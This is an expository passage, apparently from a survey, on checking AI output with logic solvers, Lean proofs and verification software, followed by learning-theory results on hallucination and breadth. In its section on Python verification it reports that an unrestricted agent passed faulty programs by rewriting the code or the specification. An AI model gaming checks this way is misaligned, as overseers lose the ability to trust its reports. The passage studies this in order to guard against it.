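Researchers have tried to extend this approach to larger bodies of rules, with mixed results. In finance, *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2025) used Amazon's tools to formalise accounting rules and US securities requirements. It answered 94.7% of questions about company finances correctly, compared with 52.4% for ordinary document search. The formal rules contributed only 4.3 percentage points of this gain, and most of the rest came from letting the model work in steps with a calculator, program code and web search. The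 rules served only as guidance in the prompt and no solver checked the answers, so the result does not show that a solver could verify a model's financial answers.

The evidence on welfare benefits comes closer to a real check. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) formalised the rules of CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme, and used a solver to test whether agencies' explanations for 50 decisions were consistent with the law. In one case, an agency had ended a single person's benefits because an income of $2,678 exceeded the limit of $2,082. The solver accepted this explanation, but rejected it when the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" and kept the explanation the same.

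Overall, 97.7% of the results were right. But each case depended on a single legal provision, and reversing the decision creates about the most obvious contradiction possible. An agency is more likely to make a subtler mistake, such as counting income that the law exempts. An explanation also only had to be consistent with the rules to pass, which is a lower standard than Amazon's "valid", which requires the rules to prove the answer. The system was less good at identifying which provision an explanation had violated, scoring 0.83 for citizenship rules and 0.51 for income rules, where 1 is perfect.

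Driving law is harder still, because its rules involve sequences of events. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, had four language models translate 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, averaging 273 words each. All the translations had the same meaning for only 25% of the sections, compared with 87% for a set of robot instructions averaging nine words. A check like Amazon's, which requires full agreement by default, would therefore be unable to proceed on most of the driving code.

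NEUROSTAR tries to resolve the disagreements by finding sequences of events that one translation permits and another forbids. It has language models judge each sequence against the text of the law, then sends the judgements back for another attempt at translation. For each of 107 sections, the translations converged on a single formula, and one of these formulas was trivial. For each of the other 106, people examined one short sequence that broke the formula and decided whether it would also break the law. In 89 cases (84%), they were confident that it would.

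The models had also agreed on the remaining 17 formulas, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on agreement. Even the 89 may contain other errors, because the reviewers looked at only one sequence for each. Saha and colleagues found that the most common problem was missing vocabulary. For example, Virginia's section on aggressive driving lists behaviours such as speeding, following too closely and ignoring lane markings. The system had no variables for some of these distinctions and reduced the whole section to a rule against `ego_aggressive_driving`. To apply that rule, someone would first have to decide whether a car was driving aggressively, which the section was meant to define.

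Better translation would extend the method's range more than a better solver would. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) trains models to translate questions and answers about policies into logic. Its training examples also come from language models, so they may contain the same kinds of misreading.

*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), which covers rules about who may see or change records, shows the gap between translation and enforcement especially clearly. The language model's translation matched the reference exactly for about 44% of 714 sentences. Software from NIST, the US standards agency, then enforced the translated rules and gave the expected result for all 390 test requests. But the software could not check conditions attached to a permission. For 13.7% of permissions, dropping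 the conditions gave people more access than the policy allowed. A stricter version denied 23 of the requests that the first version had granted.

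## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

Amazon's check must translate every answer out of English before a solver can test it. In mathematics, a model can write its whole argument in a formal language, so at most the question needs translating. Lean is a programming language and proof checker. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier steps. In his talk *Lean*, Leo de Moura (2026), the language's chief architect, adds that anyone can export a proof and check it with separate software.

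### What Lean checks

Here is a short theorem in Lean, without its proof:

`theorem odd_square (n : ℕ) (h : Odd n) : Odd (n * n)`

The brackets hold the assumptions that n is a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) and that n is odd. The part after the last colon is the claim that n × n is also odd.

To prove that the square of an odd number n = 2k + 1 is odd, a model must find a whole number m for which n × n = 2m + 1. The right choice is m = 2k² + 2k, because both sides then equal 4k² + 4k + 1. If the model guesses m = 2k² + k instead, Lean rejects the proof. Testing only n = 1 would miss the mistake, because both sides equal 1, but at n = 3 the left side is 9 and the right side is 7.

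A model can generate any number of candidate proofs, and a program discards those that fail. The program rejects a wrong proof even if the model repeats it consistently, whereas a repeated error can pass a test that only checks whether the model's answers agree.

This depends on the kernel having no bugs, and in July 2026 it had one. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about number sequences, and Lean accepted it only because of the bug. According to de Moura's account, quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving the bug report. According to the release notes for Lean (2026), a separate checker, nanoda, did not have this bug. But nanoda had a different one, since fixed, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Running two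 checkers makes a false proof much less likely to pass, but does not rule it out.

### How Aristotle searches for a proof

Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, counts a problem as solved only when it has a complete machine-checked proof. The company's paper *Aristotle* (2025) describes the process:

1. A language model writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose.
2. It breaks the proof into lemmas, which are intermediate results with short proofs of their own.
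3. It translates the statement of each lemma into Lean and corrects any that produce error messages.
4. A search program tries to prove the lemmas and then the theorem. A model suggests a step, Lean carries it out, and the program sees what is left to prove.
5. If the theorem is still unproved, the model keeps the lemmas that worked, proposes new ones and tries again.

One step can leave several goals, all of which need proofs. The search picks the most promising step, then works on the hardest goal that step leaves, because a single unprovable goal makes the whole step useless. It also tries to prove the negation of each goal, to abandon false ones early. On large runs, Harmonic retrains the model between rounds on the model's own attempts at the problem.

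Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It handled geometry with a separate solver outside Lean. People translated the six problem statements by hand, and the system did the rest. Its prose draft for one problem confused sequences that always decrease with sequences that decrease at some point. This error is easy to overlook in prose, but the flawed argument could not be proved in Lean, and Aristotle repaired it while formalising the proof.

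Success rates on unsolved research problems were much lower at first. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri et al., May 2026) reported that its best agent had settled 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős (2.5%), at a few hundred dollars per problem. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences (9%). A simpler agent that just alternated between writing proofs and checking them in Lean solved the same Erdős problems, but at a higher cost on the hardest ones.

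### When the search finds nothing

A user may still get part of a proof when the system fails to solve a problem. In *Using the Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, Lau (2026) gave Aristotle the hardest problem from the 2009 Olympiad. A grasshopper makes n jumps of different lengths to the right, and the task is to show that some order of the jumps avoids n − 1 forbidden points. After about eight hours, Aristotle returned four proved lemmas about swapping neighbouring jumps and a summary of the counting argument it had not completed. The file contained the placeholder `sorry` instead of a proof of the main theorem.

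`sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A file that contains it still compiles, so a user who checks only for successful compilation could mistake an abstention for an answer.

Davis (2026) complained in *Aristotle Partial Results*, a forum post from February, that on hard problems Aristotle usually returned the original statement with nothing proved. Davis would have preferred to know what it had tried.

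A theorem that one system fails to prove may still be true, and another system may be able to prove it. *LeanMarathon* (2026) tested a system of that name against Aristotle on two research papers, giving both systems the papers and the statements to formalise. Aristotle ran for more than 40 hours on the first paper and more than 24 on the second, left gaps in both, and reported that the second probably needed "a dedicated team effort". The LeanMarathon system proved every target statement.

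### Two conjectures settled in November 2026

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. The diameter of such a shape is the greatest number of edges needed to get from one corner to another by the shortest route. Hirsch had asked whether a shape with n sides in d dimensions always has a diameter of at most n − d. A cube, which has six sides in three dimensions, meets this limit with a diameter of 3. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its diameter was only 5% above the limit. The polynomial version of the conjecture allowed a much higher limit, which could be any polynomial in n and d.

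Gil Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an open online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove the conjecture. It says that the number of edges needed to travel between any two corners of a polytope, a shape with flat sides, is at most a polynomial in the number of sides. OpenAI's proof shows that no polynomial is large enough. The simplex method, a standard way of solving optimisation problems, traditionally moves from corner to corner along the edges of such a shape, so it cannot be efficient on every problem if it can visit only exact corners.

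In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts writes that she has not looked at the proof but believes the result because it has a Lean certificate, a formal proof that others can check. According to an AI model's answer that Huiberts relays, the smallest shape in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, so no computer could check the result by building the shape and counting its edges.

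The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, proved the same month, is about polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose value lies between 0 and 1. A variable's influence measures how much the value tends to change when that variable flips. If such a polynomial varies enough overall, at least one variable must have a substantial influence, at least roughly 1/d⁶ for a polynomial of degree d.

This limits what quantum computers can do. If a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. An ordinary computer can find an influential bit, read it, and repeat until the remaining bits hardly matter. For yes-or-no questions on most inputs, the ordinary computer therefore needs only polynomially more reads than the quantum computer. Faster quantum methods for factoring numbers are unaffected, because they rely on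 inputs with a special structure.

The startup Physical Superintelligence found a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with an internal Anthropic model. Aaronson (2026) announced the result in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* before he understood the proof. He believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone through the argument. In 2019 he had written about an earlier attempt that turned out to be wrong. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, have since reorganised the new proof into four main steps for other researchers. Lean can establish that the theorem is true, but mathematicians also want to know why it is true, which still requires a readable account.

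Some formal proofs are far too long to read. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Checking such a long proof can also require a powerful computer. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, it asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at the code. Buzzard writes in his blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) that his own computer ran out of memory, and that he could compile the code only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

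Experts have to spend time checking proofs that are written in prose rather than in a form a computer can check. For a test by First Proof (2026), thirty reviewers met for two days in October to grade five AI systems on ten research problems. The best system solved nine, while every submission from the one system built on an open-weight model contained major errors. First Proof gave negative scores for wrong answers so that systems would submit nothing when they had no proof.

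OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 gives an idea of how much correct work a strict gate would withhold. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Three of the others were retracted because of a sign error. Releasing only the papers with Lean code would have withheld those three and nearly 400 more. Most of the 400 may well be correct, although OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). Even when a paper has some Lean code, Lean may not have checked its main result.

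### Proving the wrong theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no cube is the sum of two cubes, no fourth power the sum of two fourth powers, and so on, as long as the numbers are positive. A natural way to write it in Lean is:

`∀ x y z n : ℕ, n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n`

Xena shows how easily a formalisation can go wrong, using a statement equivalent to this one: for all natural numbers x, y, z and n, if n is more than 2, then xⁿ + yⁿ does not equal zⁿ. The statement is false in Lean because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

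That mistake would waste time but would not produce a false result, because no valid proof of the statement exists. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is worse. If someone typed `n < 0` instead of `n > 2`, the theorem would be trivially true because no natural number is below 0. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and a careless reader might think Lean had confirmed Fermat's Last Theorem. A surprisingly short proof of a hard problem is therefore a reason to reread the statement.

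Experts make such mistakes too. When Harmonic ran Aristotle on a few chapters of a Lean textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao, it found four exercises that were false as written and gave a counterexample to each. Aristotle tries to disprove each goal, which helps with errors like these but can't detect a true statement that differs from the one the author intended.

A valid proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. By Xena's count, the Lean code for about 38 (13%) of the 290 OpenAI theorems that have it doesn't include a statement of the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but someone who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that it did.

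AI translation of research mathematics is still unreliable. In *AIProver*, Vijay Ganesh (2026) measured how often systems kept the original meaning when turning theorems and proofs from prose into Lean. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex did so for 41.9% and 34.1% of the test items. With AIProver's added checks and instructions, they reached 79.8% and 62.4%. Some failures may be translations that did not compile, which Lean would have caught, so these figures do not show how often a user would be misled.

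The essay *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that this is still worthwhile, because checking a translated statement takes far less work than checking a proof. That is true of Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line, but less true where Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, lacks the necessary definitions. A recent Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, first needed more than 10,000 lines of new code.

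The company Axiom has formalised a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code define the terms in the theorem's statement. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence for the statement's correctness is that Axiom's system could prove it, presumably because a mistake in such a detailed list would probably have made the statement false and so unprovable.

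### From theorems to software

A program is already in a formal language, so a computer can in principle prove things about it. The claim to prove is a specification of what the program should do. According to de Moura, a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean, ran its tests and then proved the code correct for every possible input. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that Aristotle proved 160 of the 189 formal specifications in the VERINA benchmark correct and 23 false, leaving six undecided.

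Tests can't provide the same assurance, because they cover only the inputs that someone tries. Suppose a program should add 1 to each number in a list and then take the average, but it adds 1 only once, to the total. It gives the right answer for every one-item list, such as 6 for [5], but for [0, 0] it returns 0.5 instead of 1. The program would pass a test suite containing only one-item lists, but an attempt to prove it correct for all lists would fail.

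That example comes from *Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri, 2026), which extends the method to Python, a popular language with little support for formal proof. An AI agent translates the program and its specification into Dafny, a language built for verification, and then searches for a proof that the program is correct or that it fails on some input. If it finds neither, it gives no verdict. A failed search is not evidence of a bug, since the proof may be hard to find.

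Lahiri tested it on 103 correct and 103 faulty Python programs, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and compared it with two simpler methods. The counts for the unrestricted agent are calculated from percentages.

| Method | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation in fixed stages, then proof | 118 | 10 | 78 |
| Language model as judge, no proof | 148 | 58 | 0 |
| Unrestricted agent with the same verifier | about 101 | about 101 | about 4 |

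The staged method gives 48 fewer wrong verdicts than the judge, but also 30 fewer right ones. This trade-off is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong verdict is more than about 0.6 times the benefit of a right one, which is surely true for most software that people depend on.

The unrestricted agent "proved" 98% of the faulty programs correct. Dafny's verifier worked correctly, but the agent had given it the wrong thing to prove. In 57% of these cases the agent had rewritten the program, in 35% it had restated the specification, and in the rest it had assumed what it needed for the proof. The staged method prevents much of this by fixing the assumptions before the agent sees the specification. It also ties each line of the translation to a line of the original and blocks changes to the program during the proof search.

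Those safeguards still depend on a capable model. With the smaller GPT-5 mini, the staged method proved 56 of the correct programs but also 38 of the faulty ones. Even with the stronger model, the method got four of its eight verdicts wrong on programs that used imported modules or unusual built-in functions.

Most of the wrong verdicts came from assumptions that the program's description left out or that the translation got wrong. For example, one description of a program to compute 2ⁿ modulo p left out the requirement that p be positive. The system found that the program broke its specification when p was −1, which is true but probably not what the author cared about.

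In another case, a faulty program returned a list's maximum plus 1. When the agent wrote a Dafny version of Python's `max` function, it copied the fault from the program, so the program matched the specification and the proof succeeded. Running the original program once on almost any list would have exposed the error. Developers have good reason to use tests as well as proofs, because a proof covers every input but applies only to the translated program, and even a few tests check the original.

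Like Amazon's solver, Lean cannot check claims about the world. It can prove that 6,650 is greater than 6,400, but not that the Nile is 6,650 kilometres long.

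## Theorems on whether avoiding errors must cost breadth

Most of the defences so far withhold some right answers along with the wrong ones. Better engineering can reduce that loss, but mathematicians have proved limits on how much. The best-known claims about those limits seem to contradict each other. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) presents a proof that every language model will hallucinate. OpenAI calls that belief a common misconception, arguing that a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

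Xu and colleagues assume that every question has exactly one correct answer, and they count any other output as a hallucination. They number the questions and the models in some class, such as those that run within a practical time limit. They then choose the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's output, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's output, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. In a stronger version, the answer to question 50 differs from the outputs of all the first 50 models, so each model is wrong on every question from its own number onwards.

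This proof defines the truth in terms of the models' answers, and there is no reason to think real birthdays or statutes follow such a pattern. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (*On the Limits of Language Generation*, 2024) add that the result is easy to prove when so many different truths are possible. For example, a model that has read the start of a sequence of 0s and 1s cannot know the next digit if either could follow. Xu and colleagues say their theorem does not apply to a model that can draw on outside knowledge, such as a database.

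The theorem conflicts with OpenAI's reply only if the model has to answer every question. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may decline any number of questions before it answers one. They claim only that once it answers a question outside its training examples, that answer is wrong in some possible world. A model that repeats correct answers from its training examples and declines everything else does not hallucinate in any possible world.

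OpenAI is therefore right that a model can avoid hallucinating, but this leaves open how much breadth it must give up. OpenAI gives the example of a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can decline every question in that language, whereas a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate its confidence each time. The small model makes no errors in Māori because it answers no questions in the language.

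### Facts that appear once in the training text

Kalai and colleagues put numbers on the problem for a model trained only to predict the next word. They compare writing statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Half of the statements in this test come from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors. The other half are false statements chosen at random from E plausible ones. A language model can take the test by accepting every statement to which it assigns a probability above 1/E. Their theorem is:

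error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. V/E is usually small, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right (every birthday has 364 wrong dates). The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which here means the gap between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often the training text contains them. It does not measure whether the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

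The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test. Each false statement that the model accepts makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/E. The model may also reject valid statements. If it is calibrated, it still writes rejected statements, as a group, as often as they appear in the training text. Nearly all of this output is false, because each rejected statement has a tiny probability and the false ones far outnumber the valid ones.

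For facts that follow no pattern, the theorem leads to a simpler estimate. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of one-off mentions to estimate the chance that the next mention will be of someone new. About 20% of further mentions would therefore be of people whose birthdays the model has never read. A calibrated model gives dates for such people about as often as the text does, and almost all of those dates are wrong. The model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

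The bound is weaker when data are limited. With N training examples and a share s of one-off facts, the full lower bound on the error rate for birthdays is s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ. For s = 20% and perfect calibration (δ = 0), this is 8% with a million examples, 18% with 100 million and 19% with 10 billion. With 10,000 examples, the bound is below zero and therefore uninformative. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method has an error rate close to 20%, so with enough data the bound can barely be raised.

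These figures show why subjects full of rare facts lose the most coverage when a developer suppresses errors. Suppose users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them, and the model remembers every birthday it has read. It must still decline about 20% of questions to avoid errors, leaving coverage at about 80%. If 60% of the facts in a subject appear only once, coverage falls to about 40%. For country capitals, which all appear many times, coverage can stay close to 100%.

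This abstention loses hardly any right answers, since a guess at an unknown birthday is almost always wrong. Most of the right answers that gates withhold in practice come from facts the model learned but cannot distinguish from its guesses. The theorem does not show that losing these answers is unavoidable.

The bound also does not force errors on a finished chatbot. If a model always replies "I don't know" and such replies make up 1% of the training text, the model rejects the other 99% of valid statements, which gives a misclassification rate of 49.5%. Doubling that gives 99%, but δ is also 99%, because the model always abstains and abstentions make up only 1% of the text, so the bound is zero or below. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a well-trained chatbot should be poorly calibrated in this sense. Later training has to move the model away from imitating how often people state facts.

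A low share of one-off facts does not guarantee few errors either. Books and articles usually appear in several places, such as publishers' pages and other works' reference lists, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store titles and that a database would be more reliable. They also give an example of a model too simple for its task, an older kind of language model that chose each word from the previous two alone. After "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence beginning with "He", such a model bases the next word only on "out of". It cannot choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind", so it is wrong at least half the time if both sentences are equally common.

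### Generating valid statements without knowing the rules

Another group of theorems does not assume calibration. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game between an algorithm and an adversary. A "language" is any infinite set of strings, which can stand for all the valid statements in a subject. The algorithm has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages. The adversary secretly picks one and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each example, the algorithm must output a string that has not appeared yet. It receives no feedback on whether its outputs are correct, and it wins if, after some finite time, every string it outputs belongs to the chosen language.

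In the 1960s and 1980s, Mark Gold and Dana Angluin studied a harder version in which the algorithm must name the language. They found this impossible for most interesting lists of candidates. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generating valid strings is possible for every list. Their algorithm builds a chain of candidates that fit the examples, each contained in the one before. The true language is somewhere in the chain. The algorithm never identifies which candidate it is, but if it moves far enough down the chain, everything it outputs belongs to the true language.

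The drawback is that the sets keep getting smaller. Kleinberg and Mullainathan called this a tension between validity and breadth, and asked whether it was unavoidable. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that it is, if breadth means eventually being able to produce every valid string that has not yet appeared. If the correct language cannot be named from a list of candidates, no generator can achieve this breadth on that list without errors. Their first proof covered only generators whose possible outputs a program can recognise, which includes models that write one word or piece of a word at a time. They removed this condition in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024).

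### An example with integers

Suppose the valid set contains all the negative integers, plus either the integers from 1 to n, for some unknown n, or all the positive integers. The examples so far are −1, 1, −2, 2, −3 and 3.

| Next output | Positives stop at 3 | Positives stop at 10 | Positives never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| 4 | False | Valid | Valid |
| 11 | False | False | Valid |

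Negative numbers are always safe to output. A positive number missing from the examples is also safe if a larger one has already appeared. But a positive number larger than any in the examples is never safe, however many examples there are. A generator that avoids such numbers makes no errors, but if the valid positives have no upper limit, it always leaves out infinitely many valid numbers.

No generator can avoid this. Suppose one eventually becomes both error-free and complete, whichever set is the valid one. The adversary begins with examples from the set whose positives stop at 1. At some point the generator must exclude every positive above 1 from its possible outputs, or it would make errors if that set were the valid one. The adversary then reveals 2 and continues as if the positives stopped there, until the generator excludes everything above 2. It then reveals 3 and continues in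 the same way, adding more negative numbers at each stage. In the end the examples include every positive and every negative integer, so the valid set has no largest positive. But at some point in every stage the generator excluded infinitely many valid numbers, so it never became complete.

The argument also rules out a generator that may omit a finite number of valid strings. Kalavasis and colleagues found that allowing these omissions does not help even with regular languages, which are among the simplest that computer scientists study and far simpler than English.

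Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, use a mirror image of this example, in which the valid set is either all integers or all integers from some point upwards. They prove that breadth is impossible in this case even if the generator's earlier outputs count towards breadth and a finite number of errors remain.

Other sets are much easier under their definition. If the valid set is either all integers or all integers except one, a generator can output 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on. It makes at most one error and eventually outputs every valid integer. Under the stricter definition that Kalavasis and colleagues use, which ignores earlier outputs, no generator can succeed even in this case. The apparent severity of the conflict therefore depends partly on how breadth is defined.

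### What labelled false examples change

The generator in the integer example fails because true examples can never show that a guess was too broad. If the positives stop at 3, no true example will show that 4 is false. Gold proved in 1967 that labels solve this problem. If the adversary goes through every possible string and labels each one true or false, an algorithm can pick the first candidate on its list that fits all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the true one eventually conflicts with a label, so the algorithm settles on the true language.

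In the integer example, the generator can start by assuming that the positives never stop. If 8 is then labelled false, they must stop below 8, and the labels for 1 to 7 determine where. Once the generator has identified the set, it can produce every valid number and no false ones. Kalavasis and colleagues show that such labels make breadth without errors possible for every list of candidates. They see this as theoretical support for training models on human feedback, which includes examples of bad answers.

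A verifier also distinguishes valid from false statements, but it does so on request and before release. This is closer to a model that Charikar and Pabbaraju study, in which the generator can ask at each step whether one string of its choice is valid. For example, it asks about 4 before outputting it. If 4 is valid, the generator outputs it and can ask about 5 next; otherwise it returns to the negative numbers. It never makes an error, and it can eventually output every valid positive number. With labelled examples alone, the generator may make errors until the right label arrives.

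Lean comes close to this ideal for proofs, since it accepts or rejects any proof a model submits. Amazon's check does not, because it withholds most correct answers, and a generator that had to rely on it would lose breadth again. Where no verifier exists, the value of a label depends on how much it rules out. A "false" label on 4 also rules out every larger positive. A "false" label on one date leaves 364 possible birthdays for that person and gives no information about anyone else's. Human feedback can teach a model to stop guessing birthdays, but teaching it the dates would take a separate correction for each person.

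### Partial breadth

A chatbot doesn't need to be able to produce every true sentence, so later work asks how much of a language a valid generator can cover. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei proposed a measure in *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025). They put the strings of the true language in order, take the first N, and measure the share that the generator outputs at some point. The density is the limit of this share as N grows. If the share keeps fluctuating, the lower density is the lowest level it keeps returning close to. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) explains that the ordering matters because it determines which strings count as important.

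The original algorithm of Kleinberg and Mullainathan has a density of zero on some lists of candidates, according to *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025). Better algorithms guarantee a lower density of one half on every list and eventually stop making errors. One half is the best possible guarantee, because the generator takes turns with the adversary and gets no credit for strings the adversary has already revealed. The half it misses may consist entirely of examples it was given, so the result is much more encouraging than it sounds.

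The integer example shows how such a result can be consistent with the earlier impossibility proof. Each time a new largest positive appears, the generator can risk a limited number of errors. After 10 first appears, for instance, it might output the unseen numbers from 11 to 20, then return to safe numbers until a larger positive appears. If the positives stop at some n, the generator eventually stops taking these risks, so it makes only finitely many errors. If the positives never stop, it keeps taking the risks and outputs ever larger numbers. The generator is never both safe and complete at any one moment, but it covers much of the set over time.

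An average can hide large gaps, though. Suppose a generator outputs every positive integer except those from 2^k to 2^k + k, for each k. It skips 11 numbers starting at 1,024 and 21 starting at 1,048,576. The gaps grow without limit, but they are so far apart that the density is still 100%. In *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) therefore measure coverage in every large region instead. They prove that, for some lists of candidates, every generator that eventually stops making errors must leave arbitrarily large regions almost empty.

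Kleinberg and Wei connect this to the way language models represent text as points in a space, with similar texts close together. A large empty region would then be a group of related statements that the generator rarely produces. This is the closest the theory comes to describing a system that stops giving useful answers on one subject while its overall coverage stays high. But their theorem covers the worst case, and they also identify a class of lists on which a generator can cover half of every large region when the strings lie along a line. They do not show which kind of list resembles medicine or law. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (November 2026) still treats how broadly a valid generator can cover a language as the central question.

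Letting an algorithm keep making some errors forever does not always increase its breadth. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, construct a collection of languages from which an algorithm can generate without errors in the limit, but only with a density of zero. Allowing errors at any rate, even 100%, does not raise that density. The collection is too large to fit in even an infinite list, so this result does not contradict the guarantee of one half.

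Panigrahi and colleagues also point out a flaw in counting errors per output. If a generator repeats one true statement 99 times for every new false one, only 1% of its outputs are false, but almost all of its distinct statements are false. They therefore prove separate results for generators that are not allowed to repeat themselves.

### How far the theorems apply to real systems

The assumption that matters most in practice is that the guarantee holds only "in the limit". Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm makes its last error after a finite time, but on an infinite list that time may be arbitrarily long, and nothing indicates when it has passed. A hospital therefore could not use the guarantee to decide whether to trust the next answer. Kalavasis and colleagues improve on this by replacing the adversary with random examples. The probability of error then falls exponentially with the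 number of examples, but the rate depends on their unknown distribution, so a developer still could not calculate how many are enough.

The theorems also give the algorithm an endless supply of true examples. Real training text is finite and contains falsehoods, so the possibility results are too optimistic. The impossibility results are harder to dismiss because they hold even with perfect data, but they depend on a very strict standard of breadth and on how little information the algorithm has in advance. If a developer knew that the positives in the integer example either stop by 1,000 or never stop, the generator could stay cautious until it received an example above 1,000, then safely output every positive. A subject with known rules gives a developer much more information of this kind than a collection of unrelated facts does.

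Allen-Zhu and Li trained small GPT models on artificial grammars. Kalavasis and colleagues read the results as a sign that real models can be both fairly accurate and fairly varied, even though perfection in both is impossible.

Finally, the generator in the basic game chooses what to output instead of answering questions, so it can avoid errors by keeping to safe statements. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their main result to prompts the algorithm must complete, and Kalavasis and colleagues say most of their results extend to prompts too. But a factual question often has only one right answer, which leaves no safe alternative. A generator free to output any valid number can choose −4, while a chatbot asked about 4 has to guess, check or decline.
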